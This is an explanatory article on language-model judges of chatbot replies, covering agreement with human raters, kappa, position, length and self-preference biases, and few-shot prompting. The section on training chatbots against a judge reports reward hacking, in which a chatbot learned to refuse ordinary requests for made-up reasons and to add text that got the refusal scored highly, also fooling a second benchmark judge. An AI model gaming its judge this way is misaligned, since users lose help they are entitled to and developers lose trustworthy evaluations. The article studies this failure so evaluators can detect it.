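# Language models as judges of chatbot responses

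## What a language-model judge does and how it is checked against people

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, prompted to grade or compare chatbot replies. Developers use judges to test whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one, and researchers use them to rank models. People used to do most of this work. A judge can replace them only to the extent that it gives the verdicts they would have given, so much of the research on judges compares their verdicts with people's.

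When a question has one short right answer, a simple program can check a chatbot's reply against an answer key, but there is no key for a request such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a reply shares with a reference text. This works tolerably for translation, where good versions of the same sentence resemble each other, but less well for open-ended requests, because two excellent posts about Hawaii might have very few phrases in common.

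Answer keys can also miss what users care about. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked two models a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. The models were LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after such training. Both correctly answered that the money supply increases. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA-13B repeated itself about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs. An answer key for the first question gives both models the same mark, though hardly any user would rate them equally after reading the second answers.

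Human raters notice the difference at once, but they are slow and expensive. A language-model judge costs little per verdict and writes out its reasons. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 182.7 million judging calls in a single study. Zheng and colleagues also had reason to expect decent verdicts, because developers had already trained models like GPT-4 on human preferences, and some of those preferences should carry over into grading.

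### One judging call

A judge receives a prompt containing instructions, the user's request, the reply or replies to grade, and the required format for the verdict. It returns text, usually a short paragraph of reasons followed by a score or choice that an ordinary program can extract. For the Federal Reserve conversation, the prompt contained both models' answers to both questions but no description of the person asking. GPT-4 rated Vicuna-13B's reply more helpful, citing its three clear examples and LLaMA-13B's repetition and lack of clear examples.

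One verdict on one conversation is weak evidence of a model's quality, so researchers run the judge over a fixed set of questions and combine the results. If the judge gives scores, they average them. On MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, GPT-4 scored each of a model's 160 answers out of 10. LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61, Vicuna-13B 6.39, GPT-3.5 7.94 and GPT-4 itself 8.99, though this last score is somewhat suspect because judges may favor their own replies. If the judge instead chooses between two replies, researchers rank the models by win rate, the share of matchups that a model wins, averaged over its opponents.

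### Pairwise, pointwise and reference-based grading

In pairwise grading, the judge sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs of models grows quickly, from 15 with 6 models to 1,225 with 50. Judges tend to favor a reply for its position, so researchers often run each pair twice with the order swapped, which doubles the cost.

Pointwise grading scores each reply by itself, so the number of judgments grows only in proportion to the number of models. But it is less sensitive to differences between replies. Two replies may both get an 8 even though a reader who saw them side by side would easily prefer one. The scores may also shift if the developer changes the judge model, which would make last year's scores no longer comparable with this year's.

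Reference-based grading adds a correct or model answer to the prompt, and it can be combined with either of the other formats. It helps most when a question has a right answer, and does little for tasks like the post about Hawaii. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten math questions, twice each, and with the ordinary prompt it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misgraded, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then added its solution to the judging prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

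### The 2023 comparison with people

Researchers who check judges of chatbot replies against people largely follow the pattern of Zheng and colleagues, who used two sources of human votes. For the first, MT-Bench, they wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to math, and collected answers from six models. They then had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers, which produced about 3,000 votes. The second source was Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the current design, in which the visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad" and learns the models' names only afterwards.

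Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the chance that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a random question. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the MT-Bench labelers 85% of the time, and two labelers agreed with each other 81% of the time. When ties were included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

The first pair of numbers is more flattering to GPT-4 because it leaves out ties. This removes about a third of the comparisons, presumably the hardest to call, and raises the score for random guessing from 33% to 50%. Those figures also cover only one turn of the conversations. On the other turn, with ties included, two people agreed 67% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time. It is therefore fair to call GPT-4 about as good as another labeler, but not better than people. Agreement ranged from 70% when two models were close in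 quality to nearly 100% when one was far ahead, so a developer comparing a chatbot with a slightly changed version of itself can expect agreement near 70%.

### Percentages, correlation and kappa

Percentage agreement is easy to understand and easy to inflate. Imagine that a judge and a person each mark the same 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable:

| | Person: acceptable | Person: unacceptable | Total |
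|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 replies, so the observed agreement is 0.80. But both say "acceptable" 80% of the time, and two raters who did that at random would often coincide. They would both say "acceptable" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and both say "unacceptable" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes 0.68 in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters actually fill:

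κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 counts as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

A program that returns "acceptable" for every reply would also agree with the person on 80 replies out of 100, but its kappa would be 0. If the judge and the person had each split their verdicts evenly, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

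In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) reanalyzed the 2023 MT-Bench votes and found that human raters matched the majority human vote 82.7% of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two raters, was only 0.478 among the humans and 0.396 for GPT-4 against the humans.

Correlation measures whether a judge's scores rise and fall with people's, not whether they match. A judge that gives every reply two points less than a person does has a perfect correlation of 1 with that person but never gives the same score. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge that is too harsh by a constant amount, with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45. Of the 54 models they tested at grading answers against a reference, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 of those also had kappas in line with those between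 the human annotators. Constant harshness doesn't matter when ranking chatbots, but it does when deciding whether a reply is good enough to show to a customer.

### Why the yardstick is other people

How often recent judges agree with people varies by task, and so does how often people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators decided whether replies broke a specific written rule. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants with pass/fail items, the judge agreed with people 82.6% of the time (κ = 0.63), and people agreed with each other 79.3% of the time (κ = 0.56). Agreement was lower in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), where annotators chose which of two systems the user would find more satisfying. Two judges averaged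 59.0% agreement with the annotators (κ = 0.34), who agreed with each other only 47.4% of the time (κ = 0.19).

Perfect agreement with people is the wrong target for a judge. On an open-ended question, there is often no fact that settles which reply is better, so a judge that always matches one rater must disagree with raters who chose differently. In an example from Cao and colleagues, nineteen model judges split 8 to 11 over two replies about a home workout. All nineteen rated one reply as more specific, and all eighteen that gave a stable answer rated the other as more insightful. They differed over which quality should count more. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on a small set of mostly contested cases, agreeing on 92.8% of the individual qualities and 57.6% of the overall choices.

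Judges also do better when people agree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each reply, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time. On yes-or-no verdicts, the judge matched the winning label in 93% of the unanimous cases and 75.5% of those where no more than two of the five agreed.

Agreement between people is an imperfect benchmark for a judge. Researchers often measure how well the judge agrees with the majority vote of several people, then compare that figure with the agreement between two individuals. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns that a majority vote is easier to match because it smooths out individual quirks. Other studies borrow their benchmark. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, compares its judges with the 63% and 81%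 from MT-Bench, which came from graduate students grading questions mostly unrelated to emotional support. And where people barely agree with each other, as in the satisfaction study, a judge that matches their level of agreement has not achieved much.

### Repeatability is not agreement

A language-model judge can score consistently and still disagree with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two small open models run on a local machine, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Nine people scored 300 replies from 0 to 100, and each model scored every reply three times with the same written criteria. LLaMA-3-8B gave three identical scores for 97.3% of the replies and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, while the people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967. Both models also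 scored too high, LLaMA-3-8B by 23 points on average and Qwen2.5-7B by 9.5, so the more consistent model matched people less well on both measures.

The two judges also correlated better with each other (0.531) than either did with people, so a second judge's agreement is weak evidence too. These numbers don't show how well judges work in general, because both judges are small, old models by 2026 standards and all 300 replies came from a tiny GPT-2 model. Many of those replies were probably plainly bad, which may be why the humans agreed with each other unusually well.

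The judge that agrees most with people can still be inconsistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models as judges on MT-Bench, and Qwen 3, the closest to the human votes, returned the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Forcing the judge to be repeatable did not help on a separate task, spotting factual errors in summaries. Qwen 3 scored 79.2% with its randomness switched off and 80.6% by majority vote over three ordinary runs.

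### Whose ratings count as human

The human ratings in these comparisons are usually observer ratings, made by people who took no part in the conversation. This is true of the ratings in MT-Bench and *EUDAIMONIA*, and of the satisfaction verdicts above, where annotators had to guess what someone else would like. Chatbot Arena collects first-person ratings, which come from the user for whom the chatbot wrote the reply. Its voters write their own prompts and know what they wanted.

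Observers are easier to recruit than users, and several of them can grade the same reply. But in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), outside annotators sometimes overlooked impolite or outdated replies that had bothered the users. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, found a correlation of only 0.32 between outside readers' ratings and users' own. A judge that agrees with observers therefore may not predict how users would rate the same replies.

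First-person ratings also lack the usual point of comparison, which is how often people agree with each other. On a sample of 3,000 Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 64% of the time with ties included and 87% with ties excluded. Zheng and colleagues give no human-human figure for comparison, and one seems hard to obtain because only one person wrote each prompt.

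## Zero-shot judges: asking for a verdict with general instructions

A zero-shot judge gets no graded examples and no detailed rubric. The developer asks for a verdict and names a few qualities of good replies, and the model otherwise relies on what it learned in training. This is the easiest kind of judge to set up because the same prompt can be used for every request.

### The standard prompt

Zheng and colleagues wrote a one-paragraph pairwise prompt for MT-Bench. They ask the model to act as an impartial judge and pick the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. They list six factors to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must compare the replies in a short explanation, ignoring their order, their length and the assistants' names, and then give a letter for the first reply, the second reply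 or a tie. Their pointwise prompt lists the same six factors, but the judge gives a score from 1 to 10.

These instructions leave a lot to the model. None of the six factors has a definition or a weight, so if one reply is accurate but thin and the other is detailed but contains a mistake, the judge has to decide which matters more. The points on the scale aren't described either, so the model must work out what separates a 6 from a 7. Two of the factors, depth and level of detail, usually make a reply longer, yet the pairwise judge is supposed to disregard length. Helpfulness also depends on the user, but the prompt has no place to describe them.

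Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined several qualities into one verdict and mostly neglected safety. Later researchers have amended their list of factors more often than they have replaced it. For example, the GPT-4 prompt in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) has the same six factors plus harmlessness.

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, measured how much vague instructions reduce a judge's agreement with people. They used eight datasets in which people had graded summaries, stories, conversations and solutions to problems on a total of 34 specific qualities. When the prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo only for the quality of the text, from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good), its scores correlated with people's at 0.414. When the prompt also named the quality that people had graded, such as coherence,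 without defining it, the correlation rose to 0.468. With a full rubric, it was 0.469. The generic prompt was at a slight disadvantage, because it asked the judge a broader question than people had answered. Still, the results suggest that a strong model mostly needs to be told which quality to grade.

The same researchers also scored texts without a prompt, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral, two small open models, perplexity tracked the human grades better than the scores from the generic prompt did (0.288 against 0.256, and 0.324 against 0.261). So zero-shot judges may partly be rewarding text just because it is probable under the model. But this can't fully explain their scores for chatbots, since on a dataset of conversations the generic prompt averaged 0.421 across models and perplexity only 0.189.

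### A score or a choice

Scoring each reply separately produces more ties than comparing two replies directly. Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's scores into choices by treating the higher-scoring reply as the winner. On one turn of the MT-Bench conversations, these choices matched people's votes 60% of the time with ties included, compared with 66% for GPT-4's direct comparisons. With ties excluded, the two methods matched people equally often and agreed with each other 97% of the time. GPT-4 seems to have applied much the same standard in both formats, but its scores were too coarse to separate some replies.

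### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An explanation written after the verdict can only justify it, which is why the standard pairwise prompt has the judge write its comparison before the letter, when the comparison can still change the verdict.

For math questions, Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 solve the problem and grade the replies in a single call. This more than halved its failures, to 6 of 20 trials. Supplying a separately written solution worked better, because GPT-4 often copied mistakes from the replies when it solved the problem with them in its prompt.

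Newer reasoning models write out long private working before they answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B as a pairwise judge. It matched the verdicts of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, 85.0% of the time with reasoning switched on and 79.8% with it off. They also trained pointwise versions to reason at different lengths. Agreement with the larger model (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.80 for judges that wrote an average of 43 tokens per verdict and 0.89 for those that wrote 982. These results measure agreement with another model, so the gains may not carry over to agreement with people.

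### Reading the score from token probabilities

Before a judge prints "3", it computes a probability for every possible next token, and "3" may be only slightly more probable than "4". *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed using all of these probabilities. The paper observed that judges on a 1-to-5 scale often give nearly everything the same score, typically 3, and that they return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Both tendencies create ties between texts of different quality.

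G-Eval works in three steps. The developer writes a short task description and a definition of one quality, such as coherence. The model then writes its own list of evaluation steps, for instance to read the article, identify its main points and check whether the summary covers them in a logical order. Finally, the model fills in a form with a score, and the final score is the sum of each possible score times its probability:

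score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Suppose a judge gives two replies these probabilities:

| Score | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both replies would ordinarily get a 3. With the formula, reply A gets 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.2, and reply B gets 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.8. The method also works on longer scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to scores from 0 to 100.

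On a set of news summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human judgments. The correlation was 0.502 without the probabilities and 0.500 without the self-written steps, so neither addition helped GPT-4 much. The probabilities helped the weaker GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers asked it for each score 20 times and used the frequency of each answer in place of its probability. This makes the formula an ordinary average of the 20 answers. If 2 of them are 2s, 12 are 3s and 6 are 4s, the result is again 3.2.

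### Averaging repeated scores

Averaging helps with one kind of error and does nothing for another. Write a judge's score on its jth try as

Xⱼ = s + b + εⱼ

where s is the score the reply deserves, b is the judge's bias on that reply and εⱼ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². If the tries are independent, the average of k scores has variance σ²/k, but its expected value is still s + b. Imagine a judge whose scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and who gives long replies 0.8 points too much. Four calls cut the standard deviation to 0.5 and a hundred cut it to 0.1, while the 0.8 points remain. The hundred calls just make the wrong score look precise.

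Repeated calls also cost money, and some replies need more of them than others. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) shows how to divide a fixed number of calls to minimize the worst error on any reply. The rule gives the next call to the reply with the largest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the reply's scores and n is the number of calls it has already had, so each reply ends up with calls in proportion to its variance. If three replies have variances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.5 and the budget is 100 calls, they get 5, 20 and 75. Each reply's average score then has a variance of 0.02, whereas an equal split would leave the noisiest reply's average with a variance of about 0.045.

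These variances aren't known in advance, so the practical version of the method, ROBIN-HOOD, first calls the judge equally often on every reply to estimate them. It then allocates the remaining calls by the same rule, using deliberately high estimates so that it doesn't undersample a reply that looked stable by chance. Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 replies with two small judges and four qualities. For helpfulness with GPT-4.1 nano, ROBIN-HOOD's worst error was 0.265 points after 50,000 calls, compared with 0.291 after 100,000 calls split equally.

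The paper concludes that the method roughly halves the number of judge calls needed. This looks a bit generous, because ROBIN-HOOD at 50,000 calls beat the equal split at 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, and lost in the other four. The budgets are also large, at 50 to 100 calls per reply, of which the equal warm-up phase alone took about 20. More importantly, the paper's statistical model assumes that the noise averages to zero, so the "true" score is the judge's long-run average. The method therefore can't detect a bias that the judge repeats on every call.

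### Position bias

One such bias concerns the order of the replies. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan, and it preferred whichever answer came first, calling it more detailed. It cited the advice on dress and language when GPT-3.5's answer was first, and the advice on titles and eye contact when Vicuna-13B's was first. Both explanations sound reasonable, so someone who read only one of them would have no reason to suspect a bias.

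Researchers measure the effect by running each pair in both orders and counting how often the judge sticks with the same reply. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 did so on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%, and nearly all the changes favored whichever reply came first. The test was hard because both replies in each pair came from the same model and some were practically indistinguishable. More recent small models also change their verdicts often. On 1,120 pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the verdict changed 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

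Another measure is how far the first position's share of wins, counted over both orders, is from one half. In the 21-judge audit *Reliability without Validity* (2026), this gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, where one position won about 69% of the time. The gap can be small even when many verdicts depend on the order. If a judge always picks the reply shown first on 20 of 100 pairs and the reply shown second on another 20, its gap is zero even though its verdict depends on the order for 40 pairs.

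The direction of the bias also varies by model. When judges compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever came second on 794 pairs and whichever came first on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much closer to even, picking the second on 68 pairs and the first on 38. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will favor the first reply the way the 2023 models did.

A judge can show position bias even when it is able to tell the replies apart. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared original machine-learning research designs with versions containing a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the strongest order effects. But in the cases where it chose the original design in one order and the flawed one in the other, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92.0% of the time.

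Some measurements overstate position bias. To save money, many evaluation programs read the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token without letting it write anything. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges did not start with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Reading a verdict from the first token on those pairs returned whichever reply came first. The shortcut changed the measured position bias by 42 points, but it changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions.

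The usual correction is to declare a winner only if the same reply wins in both orders, and otherwise to call a tie. This seems to discard little useful information. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' first verdicts matched the reference answer only 47% to 51% of the time on pairs where the verdict flipped, which is about chance. On stable pairs they matched it 60% to 69% of the time, so a verdict that survives the swap is still often wrong. The paper also shows that a simple classifier can predict flips from the judge's internal activations before the second call, so anyone with access to those activations could skip some of the second calls.

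Randomizing the order of the responses takes even less compute. Position bias then tends to cancel out in a win rate over many questions, though each verdict is still subject to it. Instructions alone do not solve the problem, since the standard prompt already includes an instruction to avoid position bias.

### Length bias

Judges also tend to favor longer replies, but it is harder to say when this is a mistake. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalyzed the MT-Bench votes and found that longer answers won more often with both GPT-4 and the human labelers. A longer answer may contain more of what the user wanted. *Reliability without Validity* measures length bias by the correlation between length and verdicts, so its measure mixes bias with legitimate preference.

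Zheng and colleagues got around this by making replies longer without making them better. They took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 only 8.7%. All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the padding must have swayed them.

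Length bias persists in better models. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges of combined text and images were more vulnerable to wordier versions of the same reply than to a change of order. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a correction tuned on one company's judge may not work on another's, because length bias differs between model families.

Length control is a statistical correction made after the judge has given its verdicts. The researcher fits a model that predicts each verdict from the two chatbots' overall quality and the difference in length between their replies, then calculates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. If a chatbot wins 60% of its matchups overall, but 70% when its reply is much longer and 45% when the lengths are similar, its length-controlled win rate would be near 45%. The correction removes any advantage associated with length, including the advantage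 of having more to say, so it can undervalue a chatbot whose replies are long for good reason.

### Self-preference

A judge may favor replies that it or a related model wrote. A high score for its own replies doesn't prove this, since they may be better, so the usual test compares the judge's verdicts with people's. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than the human labelers did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the judges also favored some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether self-preference was real. They also couldn't test for it by rewriting replies in another model's style, because that would probably change the replies' quality.

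Liu, Iter and colleagues found a similar pattern with summaries. G-Eval with GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries above those of professional writers, even when human judges preferred the writers' summaries. The researchers suggest that a model may apply the same criteria when it writes and when it grades. However, the human judges in that dataset barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07), so their preferences are weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased.

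The standard advice, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats, is to use a judge from a different model family than the chatbot under test. This is sensible and easy to do, but it is probably only a partial fix, because companies train their models on much of the same text and toward similar human preferences.

### Which single verdicts to trust

Most of these corrections work on averages, so they don't help a developer decide whether to trust a particular verdict. Checking whether several judges agree can fail too, because judges with the same bias will agree on the same wrong answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes a Chatbot Arena comparison in which every judge on the panel picked one reply and the human voter picked the other. The sign that the panel's verdict was unreliable was that its probabilities shifted strongly when the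 replies swapped places.

Ba and colleagues turned this into a risk score, SCUR, that needs no human labels. It combines three warning signs:

- The panel's average probability is close to 50%, after adjusting for each judge's habits.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers would predict.
- The probabilities change when the replies swap places or the instructions change wording.

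For the last of these, the researchers varied one line of the prompt. They asked the judge to pick the better reply, told it that a reply with any material error should lose, or told it to check facts and instructions first.

Each sign becomes a percentile z between 0 and 1, showing how unusual the case is compared with others, and the three combine as

SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

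In one case where three of five judges backed the wrong reply, the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754. The score is 1 − (0.159 × 0.222 × 0.246)^(1/3), or about 0.79. A single extreme percentile can push the score close to 1, which is how the method flagged the unanimous panel.

On Chatbot Arena, the majority verdict of 17 judges differed from the human vote 34.3% of the time. The rate was 19.5% in the half of cases with the lowest SCUR scores, compared with 22.2% for the best of four simpler methods. On LLMBar, a smaller test of instruction-following where the judges faced both the swaps and the rewording, the error rate fell from 37.1% to 23.8%.

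The score helps decide which verdicts a person should check, but it improves only modestly on simpler methods, and a low score doesn't guarantee that a verdict is right. Nearly one in five of the "safe" Arena verdicts still disagreed with the voter, though some of these may not be real errors, since each Arena label is one person's preference. On LLMBar, when the panel as a whole was confident, the method separated right from wrong verdicts barely better than chance.

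### Training a chatbot to please the judge

Developers also use judges in training. The chatbot writes replies, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If a weakness in the judge leads it to score some bad replies highly, the chatbot can learn to write more of them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested how badly training chatbots against a judge can go wrong. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Then they trained three small chatbots to earn high scores from the smaller judges, using the same probability-weighted score as G-Eval, and had the gold-standard judge grade the results.

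Most chatbots trained with judges that gave scores without reasoning eventually earned close to the maximum score from those judges, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then fell. This is called reward hacking, in which a chatbot's score keeps improving while the quality that the score was meant to measure gets worse. Larger judges delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

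Reasoning judges only appeared to fix the problem. Chatbots trained with them kept improving by the gold-standard judge's scores, slowly at first and then rapidly after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps. But the best-scoring chatbot, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests for made-up reasons and to add text that led the judge to score the refusal as the right response. The researchers checked more than 100 of its replies by hand and found that it did this consistently. They rewrote the judge's prompt several times to target the trick, but gpt-oss-120b still gave these replies high scores.

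The trick even worked on a judge that was not used in training. In Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared each reply with one from a baseline model. This chatbot scored 89.6% on the creative writing section, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A version trained with a pairwise judge scored 90.8% on that section and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3, despite a statistical correction for style. The other two chatbots did much worse on the benchmark, so such high scores are not guaranteed.

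Ordinary agreement tests would not have predicted any of this. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86), yet training against the two led to very different chatbots. Both the gold-standard judge and GPT-4.1 gave high marks to replies that refused to help, so a developer who trains a chatbot against one judge can't rely on a second judge to check the outcome and needs a person to read the replies.

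## Few-shot judges: adding graded examples to the prompt

A few-shot judge gets the same instructions as a zero-shot judge, plus a few replies that people have already graded. This doesn't retrain the model. The examples are just more text in the prompt, and the model tends to continue the pattern it finds there. Here is a short pointwise prompt in both versions:

| Part of the prompt | Zero-shot judge | Few-shot judge |
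|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Rate how helpful the reply is, from 1 to 5. Return only the number. | Same |
| First example | None | Request: how to keep basil alive indoors. Reply: "Put it somewhere sunny." Score: 2 |
| Second example | None | Request: how long to boil an egg. Reply: "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." Score: 5 |
| Case to grade | Request: how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Reply: "Blot it, cover it with salt, then soak it in cold water." Score: | Same |

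### What examples teach and what they distort

The basil example shows that sound but thin advice earns a 2 on this scale. The instructions don't specify this, so a zero-shot judge might have given the same reply a 4. The examples also show that the judge should output only a number. They reflect some of the raters' preferences too. The egg reply got full marks with one short sentence, so these raters evidently don't insist on length.

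But two examples are consistent with many grading rules. The judge could infer that these raters reward any reply that contains numbers. It also has no example of a 3 or a 4. Models can also pick up accidental features of the example set. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-3 tended to choose whichever label was most common among its examples, and reordering the examples changed a model's accuracy by up to 30 points.

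### Do examples raise agreement with people?

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, by van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), reports the broadest test. Three older models graded texts on 29 tasks, such as rating the coherence of summaries and the risk level of medical questions. The researchers then added one example of each possible grade to the prompt, using cases on which the human raters had agreed. Average agreement with people rose by 0.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1 for Mixtral 8x7B, but fell by 1.4 for Llama 3 70B.

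The effect of adding examples varied widely by task. Mixtral's agreement on one coherence task rose from 39% to 86%, while its agreement on the consistency of summaries fell from 69% to 12%. Claude's average gain came entirely from one task, the fluency of summaries, where agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. On LLMBar, the task closest to grading chatbot replies, all three models did 0.4 to 5.4 points worse with examples. The researchers suspect that the longer prompts made the instructions harder to follow.

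They had more success when they translated the judge's labels afterwards. They compared its labels with people's on up to 100 cases per task and fitted a linear map from one to the other. Since the labels are categories, the map amounts to a lookup table with the entries

wᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + λ)

where nᵢ is the number of cases the judge labeled i, nᵢⱼ is the number of those that people labeled j, and λ is a tiny constant. Each of the judge's labels becomes the human label with the largest entry. On one medical task, for instance, the judges tended to write "non-serious" where a nurse wrote "not medical". If a judge wrote "non-serious" 50 times and the nurse wrote "not medical" in 40 of those cases, the map changes every "non-serious" to "not medical". Claude's agreement on this task rose from 6% to 80%.

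Claude gained about 10 points from the map across all the tasks, but roughly two thirds of that gain came from three tasks. On two of those, all three judges scored within a point of each other, at about 85% on one task and 80% on the other. This is what one would expect if the map returned the most common human label for nearly every case, which would give a kappa near 0. The map made no difference on LLMBar, so neither method helped there.

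*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) compares adding a scored example to the prompt with two other cheap changes. It uses RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs each request with one correct reply and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 scored every reply from 1 to 10, and a case counted as correct only if the correct reply scored higher than all three others.

| Prompt | One score per reply | Average of eight scores |
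|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a correct reply and its score | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| With a wrong reply and its score | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| With one of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| With a one-line criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |

The criterion was one sentence for each category of request. For math, it had the judge focus on the reasoning, the steps and the final answer. Adding an example helped less than adding this sentence, and the gains from examples were within the margin of error, about 2 points. With averaging, the examples made no real difference. Much of the benefit of averaging probably came from breaking ties, which counted as errors and fell from 20.4% of cases to 4.5%.

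This was a weak test of learning from people, because GPT-5.4 had scored the examples itself. Such examples can help the judge score more consistently, but they contain no information about what people prefer. Correct replies from a different category of request helped as much as those from the same category, which also suggests that the examples mainly made the scoring more consistent.

Examples may even make a judge worse. In *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested four prompts for a judge that marked replies about language teaching as pass or fail, one criterion at a time. Two of the prompts included an expert's reference answer and two did not. In each pair, one prompt asked for only a verdict, while the other added three worked examples (a pass, a fail and a borderline pass) and had the judge write a critique first.

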